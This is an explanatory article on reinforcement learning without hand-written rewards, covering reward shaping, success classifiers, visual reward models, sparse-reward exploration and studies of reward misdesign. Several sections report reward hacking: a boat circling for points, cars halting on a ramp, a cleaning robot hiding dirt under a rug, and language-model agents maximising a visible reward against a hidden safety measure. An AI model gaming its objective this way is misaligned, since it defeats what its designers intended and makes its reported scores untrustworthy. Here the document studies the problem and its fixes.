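# Reinforcement learning without hand-written rewards: curiosity, goals and examples of success

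## What does it mean to train an agent without a hand-written reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Programs have learned to play board games and video games, walk and handle objects in this way. In the standard set-up, a person writes the rule that produces the reward. The rule for chess is short: one point for a win, minus one for a loss, zero for a draw. A rule is much harder to write for most of what people would like a robot to do, so researchers have developed several families of methods that do without a hand-written rule or obtain the reward from another source.

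### The basic terms

A state is the situation at one moment. For a robot in front of a cabinet, it includes the angles of the arm's joints and how far open each drawer is. Often the robot has only camera images, which show part of the state. An action is what the agent does next, such as a small movement of the gripper. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; today it is usually a neural network. A reward function is a rule that gives the agent a number at each step. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish.

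Training seeks the policy with the largest expected return, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If a robot makes 75 decisions in an episode and receives a single reward of 1 at the last one, the return at the start is about 0.93 with γ = 0.999 but only about 0.0004 with γ = 0.9. Discounting also makes a quick success worth more than a slow one.

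The rewards are the only part of this formula that reflects the designer's goal of an open drawer. If they measure the wrong thing, the rest of the procedure will optimise for it, and a better learning algorithm will do so more thoroughly.

### One task, stated six ways

Suppose a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this task to study learned rewards, both in a simulator and on a physical arm. It defines success as the middle drawer ending at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and if the robot pulls it more than 20 mm further without succeeding at the middle one, the attempt is a "wrong-object failure".

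A dense reward pays for intermediate progress as well as for success. In its simplest form it might be

r = (how far the drawer moved in this step) − (distance from hand to handle).

Working hand-written rewards for opening a drawer have several parts. *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) describes a three-stage reward from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The robot first gets more reward as its gripper nears the handle. Once the gripper is close enough, the robot is also rewarded for how far the drawer has opened. After the drawer is open enough, a penalty on speed encourages it to keep still. *Text2Reward* (2023) reprints an expert's code for a later version of the task, which also uses the shape of the handle, a set of suitable grasping poses and the drawer's velocity. The drawer reward in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation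 for Object Rearrangement* (2022) has ten terms. Success adds 2.5, gripping the correct handle adds 1, gripping a wrong one subtracts 1, and driving the robot's base subtracts 0.004 per unit of movement.

The person who writes a reward by hand must choose every term, weight and threshold. They must also supply a way to measure each quantity, which a simulator provides but a real kitchen generally does not. The reward includes a penalty for the wrong handle only because someone anticipated that mistake.

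A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and is typically nonzero only on success, for example 1 if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open and 0 otherwise. A person still has to supply the test for success. In a simulator this takes a line of code, because the program can read the drawer's position directly. Such a direct measurement of task completion is called a ground-truth signal. On a real robot, the test can require extra equipment. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) rewarded a robot only when their system detected the second drawer fully open, which required marker tape and a camera. They also had to arrange resets between attempts, and they supplied demonstrations to help the robot learn.

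A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom seen, for example with a reward of 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. This is one kind of intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own experience or predictions and not from the task. The designer must decide when two states count as the same, since almost every camera image is new. Because the bonus does not depend on the task, *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of exploration as task-agnostic. A robot trained this way may well open the middle drawer at some point, but the bonus equally rewards opening the upper one and gives the robot no reason to stop at either, so a designer who cares about the middle drawer has to add another signal.

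The designer could instead hand over a picture of the open drawer. A goal-conditioned policy takes a target state as an input and aims for it. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, write the objective for a goal g as

ρ(g) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = g),

where P(sₜ = g) is the probability that the agent is at the goal at step t. The quantity ρ is the discounted occupancy, the share of time the policy spends at the goal with later steps counted less. (It is also what an agent would maximise if it earned a reward at the goal and nowhere else.) The person has to produce the picture, which may mean opening the drawer by hand first, and has to settle what in the picture matters. An exact match would include the position of the arm and the state of the upper drawer.

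Several pictures of success can show which details may differ. The arm may be on the left in one and on the right in another, and the drawer may be open by 60 mm or by 200 mm. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that the user need not know how to do the task with the robot's body, so a person with two arms can prepare examples for a robot with one. A common approach uses the pictures to train a success classifier, a model that estimates whether a state counts as success. The classifier's output serves as the reward. Li and colleagues train theirs with the user's examples as positives and states from the agent's own attempts as negatives.

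The person who supplies the images also supplies an assumption about where they came from, often without noticing. Eysenbach and colleagues describe someone who collects examples of tidying and usually puts things away at eye level, while the robot works mostly near the floor. A method that assumes the person and the robot visit each place equally often would infer that high shelves are better, even though they may be much harder for the robot to reach.

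Finally, the designer can write a sentence and use a visual reward model, a pretrained model that scores a robot's execution from camera images and an instruction. *Robometer* (2026) presents one that predicts both progress and success. In one of its examples, the predicted progress rises as a robot carries a marker toward a pen holder and falls sharply when the marker drops. For the drawer, Luo and colleagues gave this model eight frames of each attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", then used its estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward. The designer only has to write the sentence, position the camera and choose the model. This is very little work, but the task description no longer includes the 54 mm figure, and whatever the model learned about drawers in training takes its place.

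### A wrong objective and a failed search

A robot that does not open the middle drawer may have either of two faults behind it, and the remedies differ.

One is a specification error, in which the behaviour that best satisfies the stated objective is not the behaviour the designer wanted. Luo and colleagues found a clear case when they used Robometer to score 20,992 attempts at the drawer task. Attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.651, wrong-object failures averaged 0.701, and other failures averaged 0.137. An agent with that score as its reward gains slightly more, on average, from the wrong drawer than from the right one. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the stated objective but fails the intended task. The specification error is in the objective before training starts, and a weak learner may never find the behaviour that exposes it.

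The other is an exploration failure, in which the objective is right but the agent never succeeds. Under the sparse drawer reward, an attempt that ends with the gripper a millimetre from the handle earns the same zero as one that ends a metre away, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it opens the drawer by luck. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues note in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that reaching a rewarding state can take a precise sequence of actions, and that an agent moving at random can need exponential time to get there.

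The search can also stop at a partial solution. In *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018), a simulated arm with two joints had to open a drawer and then return to an upright position. The arm was rewarded for how far it opened the drawer and, only once the opening exceeded 0.2, received up to 1 more for being upright. Two learning algorithms without directed exploration, Black-DROPS and TRPO, quickly learned to open the drawer but never learned to return upright afterwards, which would have earned a higher reward.

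If somebody can demonstrate the task, scoring the demonstration under the stated objective is a fairly simple way to tell the faults apart. If the demonstration scores higher than the agent's behaviour, the objective ranks at least those two correctly, and the search has failed to find the better behaviour. If the agent's unwanted behaviour scores as high or higher, the objective is wrong, and more exploration will not help. A project can have both faults.

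The easiest way to fix an exploration failure is to edit the reward, but this can introduce a specification error. Adding terms to a reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping. It is a large part of reward engineering, the writing and tuning of rewards by hand, which Jin and colleagues observe is often done by trial and error. A designer whose robot has earned nothing for days might add 1 point for every decision at which the gripper touches the handle, and set the reward for opening the drawer, which ends the episode, at 50. The robot now finds the handle, but it can earn more by holding on than by opening the drawer early. Without discounting, a robot that touches the handle from the start and opens the drawer at the twentieth decision collects 20 + 50 = 70 points. One that holds the handle for all 75 decisions and never opens the drawer collects 75. The best policy holds the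 handle until the last decision and then opens the drawer, for 125 points.

Rewarding the change in closeness instead of closeness itself removes this fault. Luo and colleagues have a dense version of the drawer reward that gives, at each decision, the increase in the fraction of the 54 mm achieved. The rewards over an episode then sum to the final fraction minus the initial one, and a robot that stands still receives nothing. Asayesh and colleagues likewise reward the change in the gripper's closeness to a reference position, which they take from a policy trained on demonstrations. They also scale the rewards so that an unsuccessful attempt cannot collect as much guidance reward as a success would earn. These precautions are sensible, but each one protects against a loophole that somebody had already foreseen. Osman and colleagues say that sparse rewards make exploration intractable and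 dense ones bring in specification bias and reward hacking. Goal pictures, success examples and visual reward models are appealing largely because they might guide the search without a person having to invent the intermediate rewards.

### Several meanings of "reward-free"

Papers on these methods often describe them as "reward-free" or "without rewards", and the words cover quite different claims.

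For Jin and colleagues, the reward is absent only while the agent explores. The agent first gathers experience without a task, then receives a hand-written reward function and computes a good policy for it from the stored experience alone. A designer can therefore revise the reward without sending the robot back to collect more data, but can still write the wrong reward. The exploration stage technically uses rewards too, though none of them concerns the task. For each state and time step, the algorithm creates an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning method on it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar definition, calling exploration reward-free if the choice of exploratory actions ignores rewards from the environment. This includes a robot that pursues only novelty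 but excludes one that adds a novelty bonus to the drawer reward.

In other work, "without a hand-written reward" means that the reward function is learned from data rather than written by a person. Success classifiers and visual reward models are examples. The agent still maximises the learned reward in the normal way, and that reward can be wrong like any other.

The strongest claim is that the algorithm contains no explicit reward. Eysenbach and colleagues skip the success classifier and train a model to predict directly, from the examples and the agent's experience, whether an action will lead to success later. They state that this objective is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning where the reward is the probability that the current state solves the task, but the method never computes that reward separately. They add that with a single example of success, the problem becomes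 one of reaching a goal.

Osman and colleagues also use "reward-free" in this sense. Their method is a form of contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which states follow from an action by distinguishing true future states from unrelated ones. The method rates an action by the distance between a learned representation of the current observation and action and a learned representation of the goal, without using a reward. The user still has to define the goal, and Osman and colleagues treat this "goal engineering" as a design task to compare with reward engineering.

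## What goes wrong when people write reward functions?

Replacing hand-written rewards is worthwhile only if people often get them wrong even when they are careful. The most direct evidence comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). In a survey of 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. This means writing a reward, training an agent on it, then adjusting the reward and retraining until the behaviour looks right. The researchers then studied how this procedure affects the reward, first in computer experiments and then by observing 30 people at work.

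### A small task with 5,196 candidate rewards

Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with some walls. Food is in one corner, water is in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so a good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

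A reward for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in: [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The true aim is [0, 0, 1, 1], which rewards the agent whenever it isn't hungry. A designer might be tempted to also reward it for not being thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and discarded the combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards.

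Booth and colleagues trained agents on each of these rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action, then repeated the training with other discount factors and learning rates. The ranking of the rewards hardly carried over from one setting to the next. Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 training steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. A reward that someone has tuned until one agent learns well is partly specific to that agent and may fail with another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting the reward.

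The comparison of algorithms used 107 reward functions that participants in the human study had written. For two of the four algorithms, the best was [0, 0, 1, 1], a direct statement of the aim.

### Thirty people try to write the reward

The participants, mostly graduate students, came from four US research universities. Anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could take part. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those with the ten best agents got a bonus. The food and water could be in any two corners, so the reward had to work for every placement.

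Twenty-five of the 30 submitted a reward that was correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 submitted one that was also correct for opposite corners. The other 16 of the 30 (53%) had written a reward that did not encode the task, even though they had only four numbers to choose. These were errors in specification rather than bad luck in training, because Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly and compared its score with that of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1].

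The paper also reports that 68% of experts overfit their rewards. This means 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least for adjacent corners. For those 15, an earlier reward beat the final one when the researchers trained new agents on both with standard algorithms. The earlier reward had to give at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, with at least one of three algorithms, which is only four more steps per 200-step episode. The test also leaves out the algorithm the participant had used, so it cannot distinguish a reward that suited that algorithm from a poor choice. Some of the gaps were very large, though. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode under the algorithm DDQN, and submitted one that gave 0.2.

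Nearly all the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although any of the algorithms on offer could learn from the sparse one.

### Scoring moments when the algorithm adds them up

Booth and colleagues' notes on participants thinking aloud point to a common misunderstanding. Most participants (83%) set the numbers by asking how good each condition was in itself. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst and should get −1, and that the other two belonged somewhere in between, which gave [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. These numbers rank the conditions reasonably, but the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, and an agent that is hungry but not thirsty collects 0.3 at every step. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely.

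Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate, and mentioning it did not always prevent mistakes. One of those who did said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which has that flaw when food and water are far apart.

Rough arithmetic shows why distance matters. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. In adjacent corners of the smaller grid, the food is three steps away. A successful round trip earns 3 × 0.5 on the way out, about 10 × 1 while eating (thirst takes ten steps to set in on average) and 3 × −0.05 on the way back. That makes 11.35 over 16 steps, or 0.71 per step, so the trip is worthwhile. When the food is nine steps away, even a successful trip earns only 14.05 over 28 steps, or 0.50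 per step, which is no better than staying put. About 61% of these longer trips fail because the agent gets thirsty before it arrives. A designer who tested only the short distance would see nothing wrong with the agent's behavior.

This is a single study of one gridworld, and each person had an hour. Professionals with more time might catch more of their mistakes. But real tasks have far more than four conditions to assign rewards to, and designers seldom have a known correct answer to check the reward against.

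### Published rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed published rewards from 19 papers on driving and studied ten of the papers closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. All eight teams that described how they had designed their reward had used trial and error. Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

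Their simplest check compares two drives. In one, the car stays parked. In the other, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which the returns could be calculated gave the crash a higher return. A toy version in lecture slides by Knox, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, shows how this happens. Four steps of progress earn 1 each and the crash subtracts 1, for a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0. The published rewards are less extreme but work the same way. One of the seven, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues, gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at full speed outweigh a crash.

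The other two rewards rank the two drives correctly but penalize collisions far too lightly. One, for crossing intersections, gives 1 for a successful crossing and −10 for a collision. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, driving breaks even with staying parked at one collision for every ten successful crossings. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine rewards and compared it with accident statistics. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

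Designers have a practical reason to penalize crashes lightly. An agent that is still learning crashes constantly, and if every crash brings a huge penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or start with a small penalty, state that it is temporary, and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They also note that one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. A reward that ranks crashing above staying parked also does not necessarily produce a car that crashes, since arriving safely may earn more than either.

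They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in what the published agents had learned. They suggest trial and error is the reason, since a designer who sees the car do something terrible will change the reward until the behavior stops. If so, trial and error removes the failures that appear during development but leaves those no agent has found yet.

People find it easier to compare whole attempts than to assign rewards to single steps, and researchers have started to build tools that use such comparisons. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ask a person to pick the better attempt in each of several pairs, then score how well the reward's ordering agrees, on a scale from −1 to 1. They tested the score on 11 practitioners who had to choose among rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With it, the practitioners' success rate in picking rewards that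 trained good agents rose by 41%, and 82% of them preferred having it. The sample is small, and choosing a reward is easier than writing one, but the result suggests that people can recognise a bad reward once they see which attempts it ranks highly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses such comparisons in the last step of a guided procedure. The designer starts from a description of the task and works out which outcomes matter, an algorithm selects reward terms that do not overlap, and the designer's preferences then narrow down the weights.

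### Better learners find more of the flaws

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players. The researchers had taken the reward from the game and assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, as it does for people, who want to finish.

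A less capable agent might never have found the lagoon. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether capability makes the problem worse. They wrote nine slightly wrong rewards for four simulated environments (road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. In one traffic task, the agent controls one of the cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. The true aim includes a short average commute, but the agent's reward used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let the others keep their speed.

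When the reward is average speed, staying on the ramp can produce a higher reward than merging. Suppose, for illustration, that ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If that car merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays put and the others continue at 30, the average is about 27, even though the car on the ramp never reaches its destination.

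Five of the nine rewards reduced performance on the true objective, and in four of those the drop was sudden, as larger networks switched to a different kind of behaviour. More training, finer control and better sensors also tended to make performance worse. Checking in advance how closely the written reward agreed with the true one would have offered little protection, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where the agent exploited the difference.

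The other four wrong rewards did no such harm, so an imperfect reward is not always dangerous. One of the five harmful cases is also debatable. In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, which they were rewarded for, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true objective as the cost to a patient who cannot easily afford treatment, but another patient might be happy with the result.

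Two studies from 2026 suggest that newer methods have not removed the problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into small gridworlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Before any further training, the models scored well on the reward and poorly on safety, and reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap. The models were competent enough at the start to settle on a strategy that earned a high visible reward, so they never discovered the safer ones.

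*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the hand-written rewards that come with standard robot benchmarks. The research team trained agents on rewards written by language models, then graded the agents with the benchmark's own reward. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were members of the team, and people disagree about what looks natural. To show that the benchmark's reward was at fault, not the training, the team also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned comparable rewards. On another benchmark, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

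### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Many of these errors come from extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning. Slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Designers can add such rewards without this risk, as an example with a corridor of five cells shows.

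The agent starts in cell 1, and reaching cell 5 pays 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. Suppose the designer adds 1 for every step forward and nothing for steps back. Walking straight to the goal takes four steps and is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 10 × 0.99³ ≈ 13.6.

Pacing between cells 1 and 2 forever earns 1 at every second step, which is worth

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3.

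The best policy is now to avoid the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises from −4 in cell 1 to 0 in cell 5. A step from cell 1 to cell 2 then earns 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96. The agent still gets an immediate reward for moving towards the goal, but it is penalised for moving back.

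Over an episode of N steps, the added rewards cancel almost completely:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the sum depends only on the first and last states. The last state's term is 0 if the episode ends at the goal, where the potential is 0, and approaches 0 in an endless episode, because γᴺ does. In both cases the shaping adds −Φ(s₀), which is 4.

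| Behaviour from cell 1 | Goal reward only | Plus 1 per forward step | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.7 | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| Pace between cells 1 and 2 forever | 0 | 50.3 | 4.0 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Potential-based shaping raises every entry by the same 4, so the order of the behaviours doesn't change. The theorem holds for any environment of this kind and any potential. In Klassen's version of the proof, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of added reward (beyond simple rescaling) can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

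The guarantee can fail when final states have nonzero potential, a condition that is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the unrewarded state becomes the better choice for any discount factor γ above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when it ends only because time has run out, fixes the problem.

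The designer also has to find a useful potential. The ideal one is the best return obtainable from each state, which is what the agent is trying to learn. In an empty corridor, the distance to the goal is a good substitute, but in a maze, the straight-line distance leads the agent into dead ends. The agent will eventually learn its way out, but perhaps more slowly than it would without shaping. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, which experience can then correct. A potential can also depend on what the agent knows, not just where it is, which matters for some curiosity bonuses.

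Experience cannot correct the reward to which shaping is added. If a driving reward gives 3 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both, so the crash still earns more. Osei (2026) combined a wrong reward with correct shaping in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The agent learned from changes in this count plus potential-based shaping that guided it towards the dirt and the bin. It ended with a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24 but had not delivered any dirt to the bin.

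Osei then penalized the agent for covering dirt or still holding it at the end, and mixed in demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new agent stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. All of this was done on a single fixed layout. The repair was possible because Osei already knew both ways to cheat.

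## Why is a reward paid only on success hard to learn from?

A reward given only on success avoids many of the mistakes designers make with shaping, but it makes exploration more likely to fail, because the agent has to find its first success by luck.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps. At each step the agent has two possible actions, only one of which is right, and an error restarts the episode. An agent that acts at random gets all 20 steps right with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes.

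If the agent can save its place and return to its furthest point after an error, each step takes two tries on average, so the whole 20-step task takes about 40. Each extra step adds two tries for this agent but doubles the number of episodes that random play needs. At 30 steps, this agent needs about 60 tries, while random play needs about a billion episodes.

Some video games pose much the same problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple, the player scores nothing until reaching a key in the first room. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that this takes about 70 decisions, each with 18 possible actions. Many routes lead to the key, so the odds of reaching it by random play are better than those numbers suggest, but still poor. After 200 million frames of play, two standard algorithms, Rainbow and IQN, averaged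 40 and 0 points, compared with 4,753 for a human.

### Few rewarded outcomes and late rewards

The 20-step task is hard because only one sequence of actions in a million is rewarded, and because the reward comes long after the first choice. Either difficulty can occur without the other. If only one of a million buttons gives a reward, and does so immediately, the reward is rare but not delayed. In a 20-step game that half of all sequences win, rewards are common but still delayed.

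Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the two in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent chooses a series of velocities, and its reward depends mostly on how close it ends up to a target. It learns with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. If the agent starts out far from the target, the learning time grows roughly as

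exp(d²/2) / d²,

where d is the initial distance divided by the effective size of the target, which includes the random variation in the agent's own movements. Raising d from 3 to 5 multiplies the learning time by several hundred. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but it doesn't depend on the number of time steps. The delay only adds a shorter second phase, in which the agent has already learned to reach the target and straightens its path to save effort.

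Better exploration removes much of the slowdown. If the agent varies its movements more when it is far from the target, and varies them in the right direction, the learning time grows with the cube of the distance. Increasing the distance from 3 to 5 then multiplies the learning time by only about four. Exploring this way requires knowing where the target is, but Vastola and Rajan found that a similar increase in variation could arise by itself when the target's position varied a lot between episodes.

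Long tasks can still be hard despite these results. The agent in the model is rewarded for the sum of its movements, so a later movement can make up for an earlier mistake. In the 20-step task, nothing can make up for a mistake, and every extra step halves the chance of success. The model also follows the average update over a very large number of episodes, which leaves out the noise that makes it hard to tell which action earned a late reward. Vastola and Rajan say that their model will not explain every environment.

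### Necessary steps that earn nothing

The share of possible moves that earn a reward is a common measure of sparsity, but it can rise while the reward becomes harder to reach. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) built a small map with 101 possible moves, three of which reached the exit and earned a reward. Removing up to four of the unrewarded moves raised the share from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often because some of the removed moves were useful.

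They argue that it matters more whether the agent has to pass through a bottleneck that gives no reward. Their main example is a cooperative game in which four agents must get past laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Agents get a reward of 1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit and lose 1 for dying. They get no reward for passing a laser, although the team can't finish without doing so. Two algorithms designed to discover useful subgoals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better on this game than a simpler algorithm called VDN. When the researchers rewarded the crossings, MASER and HAVEN both completed the game.

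In a smaller version with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded the team the first time each laser was crossed, using potential-based shaping to keep the best policy the same. They delayed this reward by zero to four steps. Agents learned worse with longer delays, even though the share of rewarded moves was identical. Delay mattered more here than in Vastola and Rajan's model. One likely reason is that several agents were acting at once and their neural networks were learning from noisy experience, so even a short delay made it harder to connect the reward to the crossing.

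### Success-only rewards work when success is already common

An agent doesn't have to start from random behaviour. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to solve puzzles by producing videos of the solutions. They first trained it on videos of solved puzzles, after which it solved 66.1% of mazes but only 2.4% of puzzles in FlowFree, a game in which the player connects pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Over 1,000 training steps, the maze score rose to 72.9%, while the FlowFree score stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% and ended at 2.5%.

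The training method explains much of the difference. For each puzzle, the model generates 16 videos, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 66%, almost every group contains both successes and failures. At 2.4%, about two thirds of the groups would contain no success if every puzzle were equally hard, and more would if the successes came mostly from a few easy puzzles. Language models trained on success-only rewards depend on occasional successes in the same way.

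Partial credit helped where success was rare. Zhu and colleagues wrote a dense reward for FlowFree with four weighted terms: 0.35 for leaving the original dots in place, 0.30 for connected regions of colour, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths between dots. With dense rewards, the score on FlowFree rose to 7.9%, and the score on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose from 2.9% to 6.1%. Mazes reached 72.2%, about the same as with the success-only reward. With the extra terms, the model could also satisfy parts of the checking program with implausible images when the researchers removed a penalty that kept it close to its original behaviour.

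*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to rotate a crystal into alignment using its X-ray pattern. The agent learned faster and more reliably when rewarded for reducing the angle to the target than when given a sparse reward. That angle could be calculated because the agent was trained in a simulator, where the crystal's orientation is known.

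### Searching from saved states

A simulator can also save a state and return to it, as in the 40-try version of the 20-step task. Ecoffet and colleagues used this in Go-Explore (2019). Go-Explore groups the states it has seen into cells, keeps an archive of them, and repeatedly returns to an archived state to explore from there. The original version relied on hand-designed rules for dividing the game's images into cells and explored in a version of the game without randomness.

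Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, present a newer method from Google Research called GowU, short for Go-With-Uncertainty. It needs no cells and can explore a game with randomness. Its search runs many copies of the game at once, which the researchers call particles. For Montezuma's Revenge, it uses four groups of 32 particles and works as follows:

1. Each particle picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps. It stops early if it earns a reward or reaches a state that the designers have defined as a failure.
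2. Among the surviving particles in a group, the algorithm picks the one with the highest total reward as the winner. If several are tied, which is common when rewards are sparse, it picks the one in the least familiar state. It measures familiarity with Random Network Distillation (RND), which treats a neural network's prediction error as a sign of novelty.
3. Every failed particle restarts from the winner's saved state, while the other survivors continue from where they are. If the whole group has failed, each particle goes back to a state from one to three rounds earlier.
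4. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's state. A group whose best reward is below the best found anywhere moves to the overall winner.

When Mhammedi and Cohan replaced the tie-break with a random choice among the survivors, the search did not complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

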